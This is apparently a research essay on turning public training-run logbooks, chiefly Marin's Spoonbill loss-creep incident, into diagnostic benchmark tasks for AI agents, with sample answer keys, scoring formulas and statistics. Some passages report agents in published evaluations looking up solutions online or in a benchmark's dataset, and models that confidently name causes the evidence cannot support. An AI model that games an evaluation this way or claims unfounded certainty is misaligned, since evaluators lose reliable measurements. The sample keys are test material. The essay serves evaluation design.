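Marin's later runs have gone further in publishing as they go. Open Athena, the non-profit that now hosts the project, calls the new run the largest open and live one in history in *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). The model has 535 billion weights, with 23 billion active for each token. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, links to a public dashboard, a page of curves and a GitHub record. Details of another Marin model, the 67-billion-weight Snowball, are spread over GitHub and the chat service Discord, according to Feuer (2026) in *Post-Training in the Open*.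 Chat messages are awkward to search, but they may preserve the engineers' early guesses.

Open Athena also published a predicted score for the 535B model before the run ended. The prediction could help reveal silent faults, because a run can fall behind its predicted loss even when its curve looks smooth. Hall reports that an earlier run of 129 billion weights finished within 1% of its prediction, so a fault with a smaller effect than that would still go unnoticed.

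The 535B run finished on 5 November 2026 after 18 trillion tokens, nearly four weeks ahead of schedule. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) plots the loss at every logged step and marks the points where the team changed the data, the length of the texts or the way the machines shared the work. An evaluator can use these marks to avoid mistaking a deliberate change for a fault.

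There may be fewer faults in these runs, though. About two weeks in, Hall described the run as going "almost boringly well". The design normalises queries and keys from the start, a remedy Marin had previously discovered halfway through a run. Other teams' runs are also going more smoothly. The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital* describes a 400-billion-weight model that trained without a loss spike after its makers introduced six stabilising measures at once. The older, less stable runs may remain the better source of loss spikes, even though their teams recorded them less well.

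## How could one logged incident be turned into a task with a score?

Nobody seems to have published a benchmark built from these logbooks, although a small one could easily have gone unnoticed. The nearest thing to a template comes from ordinary software. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DistDebug-Bench*, turned 120 bug reports from 11 distributed systems (programs that run across many machines) into diagnosis tasks for agents. Their method carries over to training runs with a few changes, and comes to seven steps:

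1. Choose an incident whose outcome is on record.
2. Fix the cut-off, the moment after which the agent sees nothing.
3. Assemble the case file from what the team had by then.
4. Remove anything that somebody wrote with later knowledge.
5. Write the answer key.
6. Choose the form of the question and the scoring rule.
7. Try the task on people who have trained models, and on a model that gets no case file.

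An incident from Marin's 8-billion-parameter model, which the team nicknamed Spoonbill, is a good example because Marin published the curves, the team's wrong guesses and a paired run that shows what fixed the problem.

### A loss that crept upwards

In the spring of 2025, the 8B model was responding badly to fine-tuning on sample conversations. The team suspected that the learning rate hadn't fallen far enough. Marin's first cooldown had ended at $1.7\times10^{-4}$, while Olmo 2, a similar open model, had finished at $3\times10^{-5}$. So the team lowered the rate further, to $1.7\times10^{-5}$, over about 100 billion tokens. Marin noted in *898 Tootsie Soft-Raccoon* that near the end, when the learning rate was about $2.2\times10^{-5}$, the loss started to rise slowly, without the sudden jump of a loss spike.

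Lowering the rate further made the rise worse. Switching off weight decay had no effect. Resetting the optimizer's history didn't help either, though Marin mentions that attempt only in its later retrospective on the 8B model. The next run, Spoonbill, stopped lowering the rate at $3\times10^{-5}$ to stay above the point where the loss had begun to rise. It also mixed in 0.3% chat data and about 1% FLAN, a collection of instruction-following exercises. The loss rose anyway, at about the same point or slightly earlier, according to *916 Tootsie Hypnotic Spoonbill*.

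Marin then repeated Spoonbill while logging the sizes of the weights and gradients. The problem was in the output layer, the last table of weights, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. *916 Tootsie Deeper Spoonbill* reports that this layer's gradient exploded once the learning rate was low enough, and that the loss rose only some time afterwards. When the team added z-loss, a penalty on oversized output scores, to an otherwise identical run, the loss no longer rose.

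The formula for z-loss shows why output scores can need a penalty of their own. If $x_i$ is the score of token $i$, the ordinary loss on the correct token $y$ is

$$\log Z-x_y,\qquad Z=\sum_i e^{x_i}.$$

Adding 5 to every score raises both terms of the loss by 5 and leaves the loss unchanged, so ordinary training doesn't limit that kind of growth. Marin's *ZLoss vs Not 1.4B* explains that z-loss adds a penalty of $\alpha(\log Z)^2$. Marin set $\alpha$ to $10^{-4}$, so the penalty is only 0.01 when $\log Z$ is 10, which is tiny compared with a loss of about 2, but it rises to 1 when $\log Z$ is 100.

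### Where to stop the record

Spoonbill has two reasonable cut-offs, which suit different questions. The earlier one is the end of the *Hypnotic Spoonbill* notes, where the loss has risen again, the run with extra logging has just started and the author doesn't know the cause. An agent at that point could identify the cause only by a lucky guess, so the fair question to ask it is what to measure next.

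The later cut-off comes after the logged run finished and before anybody tried z-loss. By then the file contains the evidence for the cause, so it is reasonable to ask for a diagnosis. I would use this cut-off for the main version of the task.

The dates on the pages do not reliably show either moment. On 25 April Marin created the page announcing the fix, but it had already started its page comparing runs with and without z-loss on 4 April. So the team was probably testing the answer within four days of opening the *Hypnotic Spoonbill* notes on 31 March. The notes were also last edited on 14 May, well after the fix, so an evaluator would have to check the edit history before assuming that the team wrote every sentence without knowing the answer.

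### The case file

| Item | Contents |
|---|---|
| Model | 8 billion weights, Llama 3 design; AdamW; weight decay 0.05, none on normalisation weights |
| Number format | Weights in 32 bits; most calculation in bfloat16; final probabilities in 32 bits |
| Starting point | Checkpoint after 4.78 trillion tokens, learning rate $1.7\times10^{-4}$ |
| Run A | Rate lowered to $1.7\times10^{-5}$; loss falls, then creeps up |
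| Variants of A | Lower final rate, no weight decay, optimizer reset; loss still creeps up |
| Run B | Rate lowered to $3\times10^{-5}$, some chat data and FLAN; loss creeps up |
| Run C | Repeat of B, with weight and gradient sizes for each part of the model |

The evaluator should supply the curves as numbers for all the layers in run C, because a file with only the output layer's curve would reveal the answer. The curves are also safer to use than Marin's descriptions of them, which disagree about where the rise started. It started at about $2.2\times10^{-5}$ according to the *Soft-Raccoon* notes and at about $3\times10^{-5}$ according to the *Hypnotic Spoonbill* notes. In the retrospective, the loss was still falling at $3\times10^{-5}$.

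Deleting the last few pages of the logbook is not enough to remove later knowledge. The runs need new names, because searching for "Spoonbill" leads to Marin's index of experiments, which gives the conclusion in one line. If the agent can read the training code, the code must be a copy from before the fix, because Marin later made z-loss the default. The task must also leave out the mathematical explanation of z-loss and any run in the public list that used it.

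Agents do find this kind of information. Jiang, Liu and colleagues used a program to search each attempt for the bug's original identifier. With one model, it flagged 102 of 360 attempts. After the team removed all code changes made after the bug report, it flagged four.

### The key and three answers

The answer key should be no more specific than the evidence. Marin attributes the failure to very large norms of the output layer in one place, to that layer's exploding gradient in another, and to exploding logits (the scores the layer produces) in its index. These explanations are closely related, so the key should accept any of them.

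The answer key should leave out why a low learning rate set off the growth, because Marin says only that the two were "interacting weirdly". It should also leave out how z-loss works, because a later experiment complicated the obvious explanation. When Marin trained models of 1.4 billion weights from scratch, z-loss increased the output layer's norm. It shrank the weights of the normalisation step just before that layer, which also affect the size of the scores and have no weight decay. An agent that blamed the normalisation step would have a reasonable case and should get most of the credit.

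The paired run is good evidence for the remedy. The loss rose in the original Spoonbill run and again in the repeat with extra logging, but stayed down in a run that differed only by z-loss. Marin used the same penalty in the model's final cooldown, and the loss was still falling when the learning rate reached $1.7\times10^{-5}$. That run also had different data and a larger batch, so it adds only weak evidence. The claim about the output layer is based on the order of events (the gradient first, then the loss) and on the success of a penalty on that layer's scores. It is better supported than most of the causes in the OPT or BLOOM records.

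*A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis* (Cai, Nie and colleagues, 2026) offers a usable way to split the points. One of its two datasets gives 40% for locating the fault, 30% for identifying its type and 30% for following the right chain of evidence. For Spoonbill, the question would be: "Why does the loss rise late in these runs? Name the part of the model responsible, what goes wrong there, and the evidence, in at most 60 words."

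| | Answer | Where | What | Evidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | The output layer grows out of control once the learning rate is low. Its gradient explodes well before the loss rises, and removing weight decay or resetting the optimizer doesn't help. | 40 | 30 | 30 | 100 |
| Partial | The output layer's gradient explodes because its scores overflow the 16-bit format. | 40 | 0 | 15 | 55 |
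| Wrong | As the gradients shrink, weight decay takes over and drags the weights towards zero. | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The partial answer gets the layer right from the curves, but overflow is unlikely in bfloat16. The wrong answer was Marin's own first guess, and it contradicts the run without weight decay. An agent could also have rejected it with arithmetic. AdamW's weight decay shrinks each weight at every step by the learning rate times the decay setting. If Marin kept its earlier settings, run A took about 8,000 steps at an average rate of $9.4\times10^{-5}$, so the total shrinkage was

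$$8{,}000\times9.4\times10^{-5}\times0.05\approx4\%.$$

Without the word limit, an agent could list every part of the model and let the grader find the right one. Cai and colleagues had the same worry, and in one of their datasets they read only the first 20 words of the stated reason.

Someone should also read the answers that score zero. Jiang, Liu and colleagues audited 20 such diagnoses from one agent. Sixteen were wrong or incomplete, but the other four described the failure correctly and only placed its cause at a different point in the code than the answer key did. The share of unfairly marked answers could well be higher for training incidents, because their causes are less certain than those of software failures.

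### Trying the task out

At least three engineers who have trained large models should attempt the task separately, using only the case file, before seeing the key. If they all name the output layer, the file contains enough evidence. If they disagree, the key is wrong or the evidence is too thin, and the evaluator should repair the task or drop it. Cai and colleagues write their keys in a similar way, with three experts independently revising a draft and a fourth, more senior expert settling the differences. The team planted every fault themselves but still discarded many cases, because some faults left too little evidence for an expert to explain and others turned into a different failure from the one intended.

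A control run without the case file shows how much of the score comes from guessing. In *DistDebug-Bench*, on 66 reports that didn't name the faulty code, a model found 21% of the faulty functions without access to the code and 47% with it. Giving the model the bug's identifier but no code didn't help (17%), so it didn't seem to be recalling particular bugs.

Spoonbill needs both of these controls. An agent that reads only "the loss creeps up at a low learning rate" might suggest z-loss because it is a standard remedy, already used in training PaLM and Olmo 2. An agent that is given the run's real name might remember the answer, as with any public incident. The evaluator can then correct for guessing with the formula used for the agent that always answers "hardware".

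It also helps to include a case with a similar symptom but a different cause. In the cooldown of Marin's 32B model, the order of the training text moved the loss to a new level. An agent that answers "z-loss" to both cases is repeating a known fix without diagnosing the cause.

### Four ways to ask

The question above asks the agent to name the cause, but an evaluator could use the same incident in other ways.

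| Format | Question for Spoonbill | Score | What the record must contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the cause | Why does the loss rise? | Points for place, fault and evidence | A cause that a test supports |
| Rank hypotheses | How likely is each of these five causes? | Squared error of the probabilities | The same, and some plausible wrong causes |
| Choose the next test | What would you measure or rerun? | Explanations it could reject, adjusted for cost | Enough detail to judge each test |
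| Choose the action | What should the team do now? | Machine time lost against the best known action | The outcomes of several actions |

Asking the agent to name the cause is the simplest task to explain but the easiest to score incorrectly, because few of the causes recorded in the logbooks were confirmed by a test.

**Ranking hypotheses** gives credit for being partly right. The agent spreads its probability over, say, weight decay, a stale optimizer, too low a learning rate, the added data and the output layer. The score is the Brier score,

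$$B=\sum_i(p_i-y_i)^2,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability given to cause $i$ and $y_i$ is 1 for the right cause and 0 for the others. Lower is better. An agent that puts 60% on the output layer and 10% on each of the others scores 0.20. One that spreads its bets evenly scores 0.80, and one that puts 90% on weight decay and splits the rest scores 1.76. The format rewards an agent for knowing how unsure it should be, which matters when a rerun costs a day. Its drawback is that the list contains the answer, and thinking of the right explanation is often the hard part.

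**Choosing the next test** is closest to what engineers do in the middle of an incident, and it fits the early cut-off. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a working version at Amazon, where an agent traces training faults under human review. At each stage, the agent picks the least resource-intensive test that could reject its current hypothesis. A rerun of the failed job with a single change then confirms the cause or the fix.

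In one of their cases, a job on eight nodes ran out of memory in its first step on long texts. A small check on one node reproduced the error in about three minutes, which ruled out communication between nodes, a cause an agent could have suspected. The team traced the fault to a calculation whose memory grows with the square of the text's length. Finding it took about half a node-hour.

A simple rule for scoring such a choice is

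$$s=r\times\min\left(1,\frac{C_0}{C}\right),$$

where $r$ is the share of the surviving explanations that the test could reject, $C$ is what the test costs and $C_0$ is the cost of the cheapest test that could reject as many. A test that could reject two of four explanations, at twice the necessary price, scores 0.25. For Spoonbill, rerunning without the chat data scores nothing, since run A had no chat data and its loss rose too.

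A good agent may propose a test that nobody ran. Marin repeated the run with extra logging, but an agent might instead compare the size of each layer in the checkpoints from before and after run B. That comparison needs no training and would probably have shown the output layer's growth. The record has no result for it, so experts have to judge beforehand what each sensible test could reveal. Scoring a test by its actual result would also reward luck.

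**Choosing the action** needs less agreement about causes, because the score depends on what happened next. If $N$ GPUs are working on the job and $t(a)$ is the time from the cut-off until action $a$ has the run healthy again and back at the furthest step it had reached, the loss against the best known action $a^*$ is

$$R(a)=N\,[\,t(a)-t(a^*)\,].$$

The BLOOM run used 384 GPUs and saved a checkpoint every three hours. If the best known action after a hang is to restart at once from the latest checkpoint, an agent that first spends an hour investigating loses 384 GPU-hours. An agent that goes back one checkpoint too far loses three hours, or 1,152 GPU-hours. To get a score between 0 and 1, the evaluator can divide each loss by the loss from a bad but realistic outcome and subtract the result from 1. Some of BLOOM's stops lasted five hours, or 1,920 GPU-hours, and on that scale the two agents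 score 0.8 and 0.4.

For Spoonbill, compute would be measured in tokens, since Marin used Google's TPU chips and doesn't give the hours for these runs. An agent that recommends another cooldown with a slightly higher final rate would use about 200 billion tokens and make no progress. The 32B run fits this format better because the outcomes of three attempts from step 80,000 are known. Each thousand steps on either of the two failing branches used about 34 billion tokens.

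The best known action for an incident may not be the best possible one, and an agent with a better idea than the engineers had can't earn credit for it unless somebody pays for the run. The safest version of the task is therefore multiple choice among actions the team tried. The task also has to use incidents that a plain restart didn't fix, because an agent that always restarted would get nearly full marks on a mix of incidents like Llama 3's.

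Given the existing records, I would build most of the set from tasks that ask the agent to choose an action. I would add tasks that ask it to name the cause for the handful of incidents like Spoonbill, and tasks that ask it to choose the next test wherever I could find experts to write the answer key. Adding ranking to any of these would take little extra work.

### How many tasks make a result

A set of 30 tasks gives only a rough measure. If an agent gets half of them right, the usual 95% interval is

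$$\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{30}}\approx\pm18\ \text{points},$$

so its true success rate could be anywhere between 32% and 68%.

That assumes 30 unrelated tasks, and tasks from logbooks come in batches. Those from one run share a model, a codebase and a team's habits, and an agent that understands one of them will tend to understand the others. If the 30 tasks come as six from each of five runs, and results within a run have a correlation of 0.3, the effective number of tasks is

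$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{30}{1+(6-1)\times0.3}=12,$$

and the interval widens to about ±28 points. The value 0.3 is a guess. If the evaluator has to estimate it from the same five runs, the interval is wider again, perhaps ±40.

Extracting more tasks from the same runs hardly helps, because the effective number of tasks can't exceed the number of runs divided by the correlation between tasks from the same run. For five runs, that limit is about 17. Narrowing the interval to ±10 points takes about 96 effective tasks, which requires at least 29 separate runs. *DistDebug-Bench* has an interval of about ±7 points with 120 incidents, but it treats them as independent.

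Comparing two agents on the same tasks is a little easier, since a hard task is hard for both. But only the tasks on which their results differ help show which agent is better. If they differ on ten of the 30 and one does better on eight of those, two equally good agents would still produce a split at least that uneven about 11% of the time.

Each task is also worth repeating because an agent's diagnosis can vary between attempts. Jiang, Liu and colleagues averaged three attempts per bug because even their steadiest agent gave noticeably different diagnoses on 12% of the bugs. Averaging removes some of this randomness but doesn't add any incidents.

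### How many tasks the records hold

The table below gives a rough count using three rules. Repeated attempts to fix one fault count as a single cause, although each attempt with a known outcome can supply a separate choice of action. Crashes that a restart or a replacement server fixed don't count. Incidents count only if the record shows what happened after the team acted.

| Record | Causes that a test or direct check supports | Actions with a known outcome |
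|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | 2 | 10–15 |
| BLOOM and its trials | 2–4 | 6–10 |
| GLM-130B and IDEFICS-80B | 0–3 | 3–8 |
| Marin 8B and 32B | 4–6 | 8–12 |
| K2-V2 and other recent runs | 1–2 | 2–5 |
| Total | 9–17 | 29–50 |

These figures are judgements, and someone who read every entry of every logbook could reasonably arrive at half or double them. The GLM and IDEFICS figures are the least certain. OPT's two causes are the bug in the code that split the model across GPUs and the stray escape characters in the data. The two columns overlap because an incident such as Spoonbill can supply both kinds of task.

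Marin's share is large partly because its team reports small mistakes in its retrospectives. In the 8B run, the team lengthened the periods of low learning rate and found that the loss fell on some test texts but rose on others, including Reddit and Twitter posts. An analysis traced the rise to formatting: those texts ended with a space and the training text didn't. The team also set up a running average of the weights the wrong way round, so the averaged model scored almost the same as the ordinary one. Both would make decent tasks, because the symptom appears as a puzzling curve and an agent could check the cause.

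With 40 tasks from about seven projects and the same correlation of 0.3, the effective number of tasks is about 17 and the interval is about ±24 points. That is enough to distinguish an agent that rarely succeeds from one that nearly always does, but little else.

Other public material could add to the set, although none of it is a logbook. The *rig training logs* contain every step of 342 small training runs, with layer-by-layer statistics and repeated random seeds. Most of these runs have no incident to diagnose, but an evaluator could use them to learn how large a difference in loss has to be to be meaningful. Runs with the same settings and seed but different numbers of chips had final losses up to 0.023 apart. Plumbline is more promising. It found 61 faults in training software between September and October 2026, and Wen and colleagues traced each one to a cause and confirmed a fix or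 workaround. That is several times as many well-supported causes as all the logbooks provide. Of these faults, 42 are already fixed or reported to the software's maintainers, so many should have a public description. But they were found by deliberate searches using short tests, so a case file made from them would not draw on weeks of training.

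## Does the record contain a correct answer to score against?

Most incidents in the public logbooks have no correct answer to score against if the question is what caused the failure. A logbook records what the engineers believed and did, and they may have been wrong or had no explanation. In ML Engineering, Bekman warns that engineers very often don't know why a spike happens, and that by "understanding" a loss curve he means recognising its pattern. Even the 801-30B team, which built a system for storing evidence, writes in *No Second Run* that it can't isolate the effect of any single setting because it changed several together. An evaluator therefore has to judge how well the evidence supports a recorded cause before giving points for naming it.

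### Four grades of evidence

The best evidence for a cause is an experiment that changes only the suspected fault and shows that the symptom appears and disappears with it. This is usually too expensive on a full-sized run, so the clearest example comes from small models. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) studied runs that look healthy for most of training before the loss rises and doesn't recover. They trained models with 28 million weights and varied only the precision of the output layer. With 32-bit numbers, all five repeats stayed stable. With the usual mixture, which stores weights in 32 bits and calculates in 16, the runs failed late, and with 16 bits throughout they failed sooner.

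The next grade down is a fix that a team tested in isolation, such as the z-loss penalty in Marin's Spoonbill runs. This shows that the remedy works but is weaker evidence about the cause. Chen and colleagues found that three remedies each prevented the late failures: adding z-loss, subtracting the average from the output layer's weights after every step, and training that layer with SGD instead of AdamW. An evaluator who inferred the cause from the remedy could have written three different answer keys for one failure.

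In the third grade, the run recovers after a fix, but the team changed other things too or never tried the alternative. The 801-30B load-balancing diagnosis belongs here. Layer 15 was much less unbalanced in the main run than in the second pilot, but the team had changed the data as well as the settings. The average score after a trillion tokens also rose, from 47.8 in the first pilot to 52.0 in the second and 56.8 in the main run, which the team credits to all the changes together.

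How much a recovery shows depends on how likely the run was to recover anyway. If that chance is $q$, and the fix would certainly have worked if the diagnosis was right, then

$$\text{odds after recovery}=\frac{1}{q}\times\text{odds before}.$$

Suppose an engineer gives a diagnosis a 25% chance of being right, and the matching fix would always work if it is. If half of all such hangs clear on a plain restart, a recovery after the fix raises that chance to only 40%. If the run had already failed six times in a row, the chance of a plain restart working might be about one in eight, and the same recovery raises the diagnosis to 73%. This is why the smaller starting weights in BigScience's 104B trials are a fairly well-supported remedy for the early failures, while most node replacements in the OPT logbook provide very little evidence about the cause.

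The least reliable answers are causes that somebody only suspected. For example, Bekman writes "We think" when he attributes the 104B model's divergence to 16-bit numbers and dirty data.

| Grade | Example | What an evaluator can score |
|---|---|---|
| Cause reproduced | Precision of the output layer, in small models | The cause and how it works |
| Fix tested alone | z-loss in Marin's Spoonbill | The fix, and the part of the model it acts on |
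| Fix followed by recovery | Load balancing in 801-30B | The choice of action |
| Cause only suspected | Divergence of the 104B model | The choice of the next test |

Faults an engineer can see directly, such as a full disk or stray characters in the training text, belong in the top grade without any experiment. Only the top two grades can support a question about the cause. Nearly all the hardware entries in the logbooks belong in the third grade, because they usually record that somebody removed a machine and the job ran again.

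### Rival explanations of a loss spike

Loss spikes are the hardest incidents to write a key for, because researchers still disagree about what causes them. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) lists several proposals and treats the question as open. The simplest is that the optimizer overshoots. Near the bottom of a valley in the loss, a step of plain gradient descent is stable only if

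$$\eta\,\lambda<2,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is how sharply the valley curves. Above that limit, each step lands further up the opposite wall. In an example with only two weights and a learning rate of 0.95, the loss rises tenfold in two steps. The weights then settle in a flatter part of the valley, where the curvature of 2.01 is just under the limit of 2.11. This would explain why some spikes cure themselves, although the 2026 work on Adam's preconditioner disputes that sharp curvature is what sets them off.

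Molybog, Albert and colleagues (2023), in *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning*, blame the optimizer's internal state. Several of them, including Susan Zhang, had worked on OPT-175B, and their paper appeared about fifteen months after that run ended. Adam moves each weight by

$$\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt v+\varepsilon},$$

where $m$ is a running average of the weight's gradient, $v$ is a running average of its square, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant, here $10^{-8}$, that prevents division by zero. In a very large model, the gradients in the early layers can shrink far below $\varepsilon$. A weight with a steady gradient of $10^{-10}$ then moves at about 1% of the normal speed. Because these weights hardly change and the batches are huge, each gradient looks like the last. Eventually an unusual batch pushes the gradients above $\varepsilon$. At $10^{-7}$ the same weights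 would move about 90 times as fast, all at once, and the resulting jump makes the next gradients larger still.

The evidence comes from four models. The loss of the model with 546 billion weights spiked repeatedly, and near two of the spikes the gradients of its early layers jumped one step before the loss did. The models with 7 and 30 billion weights had no spikes, and none of their layers showed the pattern of updates that the theory associates with spikes. But one step of the argument looks wrong. Molybog and colleagues rely on a random vector being almost at right angles to the vector of its signs, which is roughly the direction Adam takes in this state. For normally distributed numbers, the cosine of that angle is $\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.8$, so the two vectors point in broadly the same direction. They would be almost at right angles only if most of the gradient were concentrated in a few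 weights.

Molybog and colleagues also don't explain why the loss comes back down after some spikes but not others. They write that confirming the theory would require a similar run with a different optimizer, such as SGD. The OPT team nearly did this in attempt 12.41, but a bug and a low learning rate spoiled the test.

A third theory puts the fault in the model's design. Takase, Kiyono and colleagues (2023), in *Spike No More*, assume that a sudden growth of the gradient norm causes the spike and ask what keeps the gradient small. Each layer adds its output to its input, which travels along a path called the shortcut. For the feed-forward part of a layer, the gradient can grow by at most a factor of about

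$$1+\frac{\sigma_1\sigma_2}{\sigma_x}\left(\sqrt d+\sqrt{d_{\text{ff}}}\right)^2,$$

where $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the spreads of the layer's two tables of starting weights, $\sigma_x$ is the spread of the numbers on the shortcut, $d$ is the model's width and $d_{\text{ff}}$ is the layer's inner width. The factor stays small if the starting weights are small and the numbers on the shortcut are large.

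The formula gives a plausible account of the 104B trials. With a width of 11,600, an inner width four times that, 64 layers and the usual scaling of $\sigma_2$, the factor at the first layer is about 186 for the default starting weights. The smaller starting weights reduce it to 56, and normalising the embedding as well reduces it to 1.3. This is consistent with BigScience's finding that both changes helped. The formula doesn't explain why the 104B model still failed, but the factor describes only the start of training, and Takase and colleagues tested it on models of up to 1.7 billion weights. They also report gradient spikes with methods that don't meet their conditions, including some that earlier teams had recommended. One method in their comparison, from the GLM-130B team, shrinks the embedding's gradient, so it doesn't reduce the size of the numbers on the shortcut.

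Takase and colleagues' starting assumption doesn't mean that the gradient norm gives useful warning of a spike. *K2-Horizon* reports a statistical model of when spikes began in the two phases of its largest run, in which only the last ten steps before a spike carried a clear signal. In the first phase, a gradient norm one standard deviation above normal multiplied the odds of a spike by 1.9. If a spike normally begins once in 10,000 steps, a norm two standard deviations above normal would raise the rate to fewer than four in 10,000. The gradient norm curve in a case file that ends 50 steps before a spike therefore gives an agent almost no useful information.

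The data explanation for spikes shows how a logged cause can go out of date. Bekman usually suspects bad data, and skipping the batches around a spike often works. But according to Molybog and colleagues, when Google's PaLM engineers later fed the skipped batches back in, no spike appeared. Chen and colleagues found that skipping the triggering batch and restoring the optimizer's earlier state only postponed the next spike. A batch can evidently set off a spike in a model that was already fragile. An answer key that lists "bad data" as the cause because the team recovered after skipping some batches would credit an agent for naming the trigger and mark down one that identified the fragility.

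A single training run can have some spikes with a known cause and others without one. *COPUS* (2026), on adjusting the batch size during training, shows spikes when the batch size grew. The learning rate had risen with the batch size, but Adam's average of squared gradients still reflected the smaller batch, so the steps were briefly too large. Other spikes in the same curves came during steady training, with no change to explain them. It would be fair to ask an agent to diagnose the spikes that came with the batch size increases.

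Newer research may already affect the sample key for Spoonbill, which gave 55 points to an answer that blamed overflow in the 16-bit format. Chen and colleagues find that rounding in the output layer leads to failure, but they don't find overflow. The shared drift in output scores that z-loss prevents would be harmless in exact arithmetic, but bfloat16 can only represent numbers between 64 and 128 as multiples of 0.5. If scores of 1.2 and 1.4 both drift up by 100, they become 101.0 and 101.5, and the gap between them grows from about 0.2 to 0.5.

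If the same thing happened in Marin's model, an answer that blamed the number format would deserve more credit. It may not have, because Marin's loss rose when the learning rate was low, while Chen and colleagues provoked their failures with unusually high learning rates. They also acknowledge that their results may not transfer to larger models. The sensible response is to date every answer key, list all the causes that the evidence allows, and keep the agents' full answers so that they can be regraded.

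### When "cannot be determined" is the right answer

Some accurate records don't identify the cause of a failure because a different cause would have left the same record. The record of the hang on Aurora is one of these, so even a highly skilled agent could not determine the cause from it.

*TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) tests whether models recognize when a log doesn't show where a fault began, using logs of simulated AI agents doing office-type tasks. Zhu and Pu planted the same fault in one of two places, then hid parts of the log until the two versions were identical. The only correct answer was that the evidence was insufficient, and the instructions told the model it could say so. They then repeated the test with a stricter instruction to rule out the other possible origins before answering.

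| Model | Named an origin anyway | Same, with the stricter instruction | Declined although the answer was there, stricter instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.5% | 0% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.4% | 13.9% | 34.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 38.9% | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Two of the five models always named a cause. A test that never accepts "cannot be determined" as an answer would not reveal this, and would give those models credit for lucky guesses.

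Zhu and Pu also varied how much of the log the models could see. When the log kept the tool names, statuses and links between events but left out what each component had decided, the models still detected nearly every failure. However, they found the step where the failure began at most 0.5% of the time, and usually picked the visible symptom instead. The logs are synthetic and the faults are all of one type, so the exact figures won't carry over to training runs. But logbook entries have much the same gap. They record many crashes and replaced nodes but few of the observations that led an engineer to choose one node over another.

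An evaluator should therefore include some incidents with no determinable cause, and score them so that neither guessing nor always declining pays. Suppose a correct cause earns 1 point, a wrong one loses $c$ points, and declining earns 1 point only when the evidence really is insufficient. An agent that thinks its best answer has a probability $p$ of being right, and that the record is insufficient with probability $u$, should name the cause only if

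$$p>\frac{c+u}{1+c}.$$

With $c=1$ and $u=0.2$, the agent should answer only if it is at least 60% sure. An agent that always declined would get a score equal to the share of undeterminable incidents in the set, so that share should stay small, perhaps one in five.

The hard part is deciding which incidents qualify. Zhu and Pu could prove that two logs were identical, but a logbook records only what happened, so there is no second log to compare. If engineers who see only the case file give different causes with equal confidence, the evaluator can reasonably score "cannot be determined" as correct. The evaluator can also create such an incident by removing evidence from one that has a clear answer. Without the layer-by-layer curves, for example, the Spoonbill file doesn't show which part of the model failed, and the best answer is to ask for them. But an experienced engineer might still correctly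 suspect the output layer, because others have seen the problem before, so asking for a probability is fairer than marking an informed suspicion as an error.

### Answers that have been public since 2022

Even a correct answer key is of little use if the agent already knows it. The OPT and BLOOM notes went online in 2022, and talks, papers and course notes have repeated parts of them since. Any model trained after that on a broad sample of the web probably had some of this material in its training data. That data may also include later theories about the failures, so the model could name a cause that the engineers on shift could not have known.

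An agent can find an answer during the test as well. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) collected cases from published evaluations in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*. Agents in hacking exercises found the solutions on blogs, web-browsing agents went to the benchmark's own dataset, and coding agents looked up a project's later versions in its change history. A pass or fail mark hides this, but a reader can see it in the record of the agent's actions. For logbook tasks, the evaluator should block internet access and search each transcript for the original run's name. These steps won't catch a model that remembers the answer.

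The closest precedent is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems taken from the public history of open-source software. An agent gets a bug report and the code from before the fix, and hidden tests check its repair. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit and said the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. Leading models had seen some of the problems in training, according to Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) and The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions.

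That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. OpenAI chose the 138 because models struggled with them, so the rate elsewhere is probably lower. Even so, an honest agent with perfect skills could score well below 100%. A model that scores above that limit may know what the original repair looked like, since a test that rejects other correct repairs will still accept that one.

Logbooks could easily have both problems. SWE-bench at least had working tests for its answers, whereas a logged cause is often one person's opinion. As with SWE-bench, most of the wrong answer keys are likely to be in the tasks that every agent fails, so experts should check those first. Scoring errors also go unnoticed in other benchmarks. Kirgis and colleagues mention a scoring bug that lowered one model's result by 16% on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks, and overly strict tolerances that lowered another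 model's result by 17% on a test of reproducing research.

A doubtful answer key can even help detect when an agent is recalling a source. The OPT paper reports that learning plateaued under SGD, but that claim rests on one flawed attempt. An agent that predicts this plateau from a file that doesn't contain it has probably seen the paper. This test works less well for mistakes that anyone might make, such as Marin's first suspicion of weight decay.

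There are three more general checks for contamination, and all have limits.

The easiest way to check whether a model remembers the incident is to ask about it without the case file, for instance by naming the run and asking why its loss rose. A correct and specific answer shows that the model knows the incident. A wrong answer is much weaker evidence that it doesn't, because a model may fail to recall something when asked directly and still recognise it later from a distinctive detail. A sensible but general answer doesn't prove that the model remembers it.

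The evaluator can also alter the details. Changing names, dates and step numbers removes the obvious cues, but 992 GPUs, 175 billion weights and a loss scale that keeps hitting its minimum still identify one famous run. A stronger test changes the evidence so that the right answer changes too. In the Spoonbill file, the evaluator could move the output layer's exploding curve to another layer, and an agent that still blamed the output layer would be answering from memory. But the numbers in a training record depend on one another. In OPT's logs, for example, making the gradients ten times larger without lowering the loss scale would create a record that no real run could produce. An expert would have to check every altered file, and a careful agent might lose points for noticing an inconsistency.

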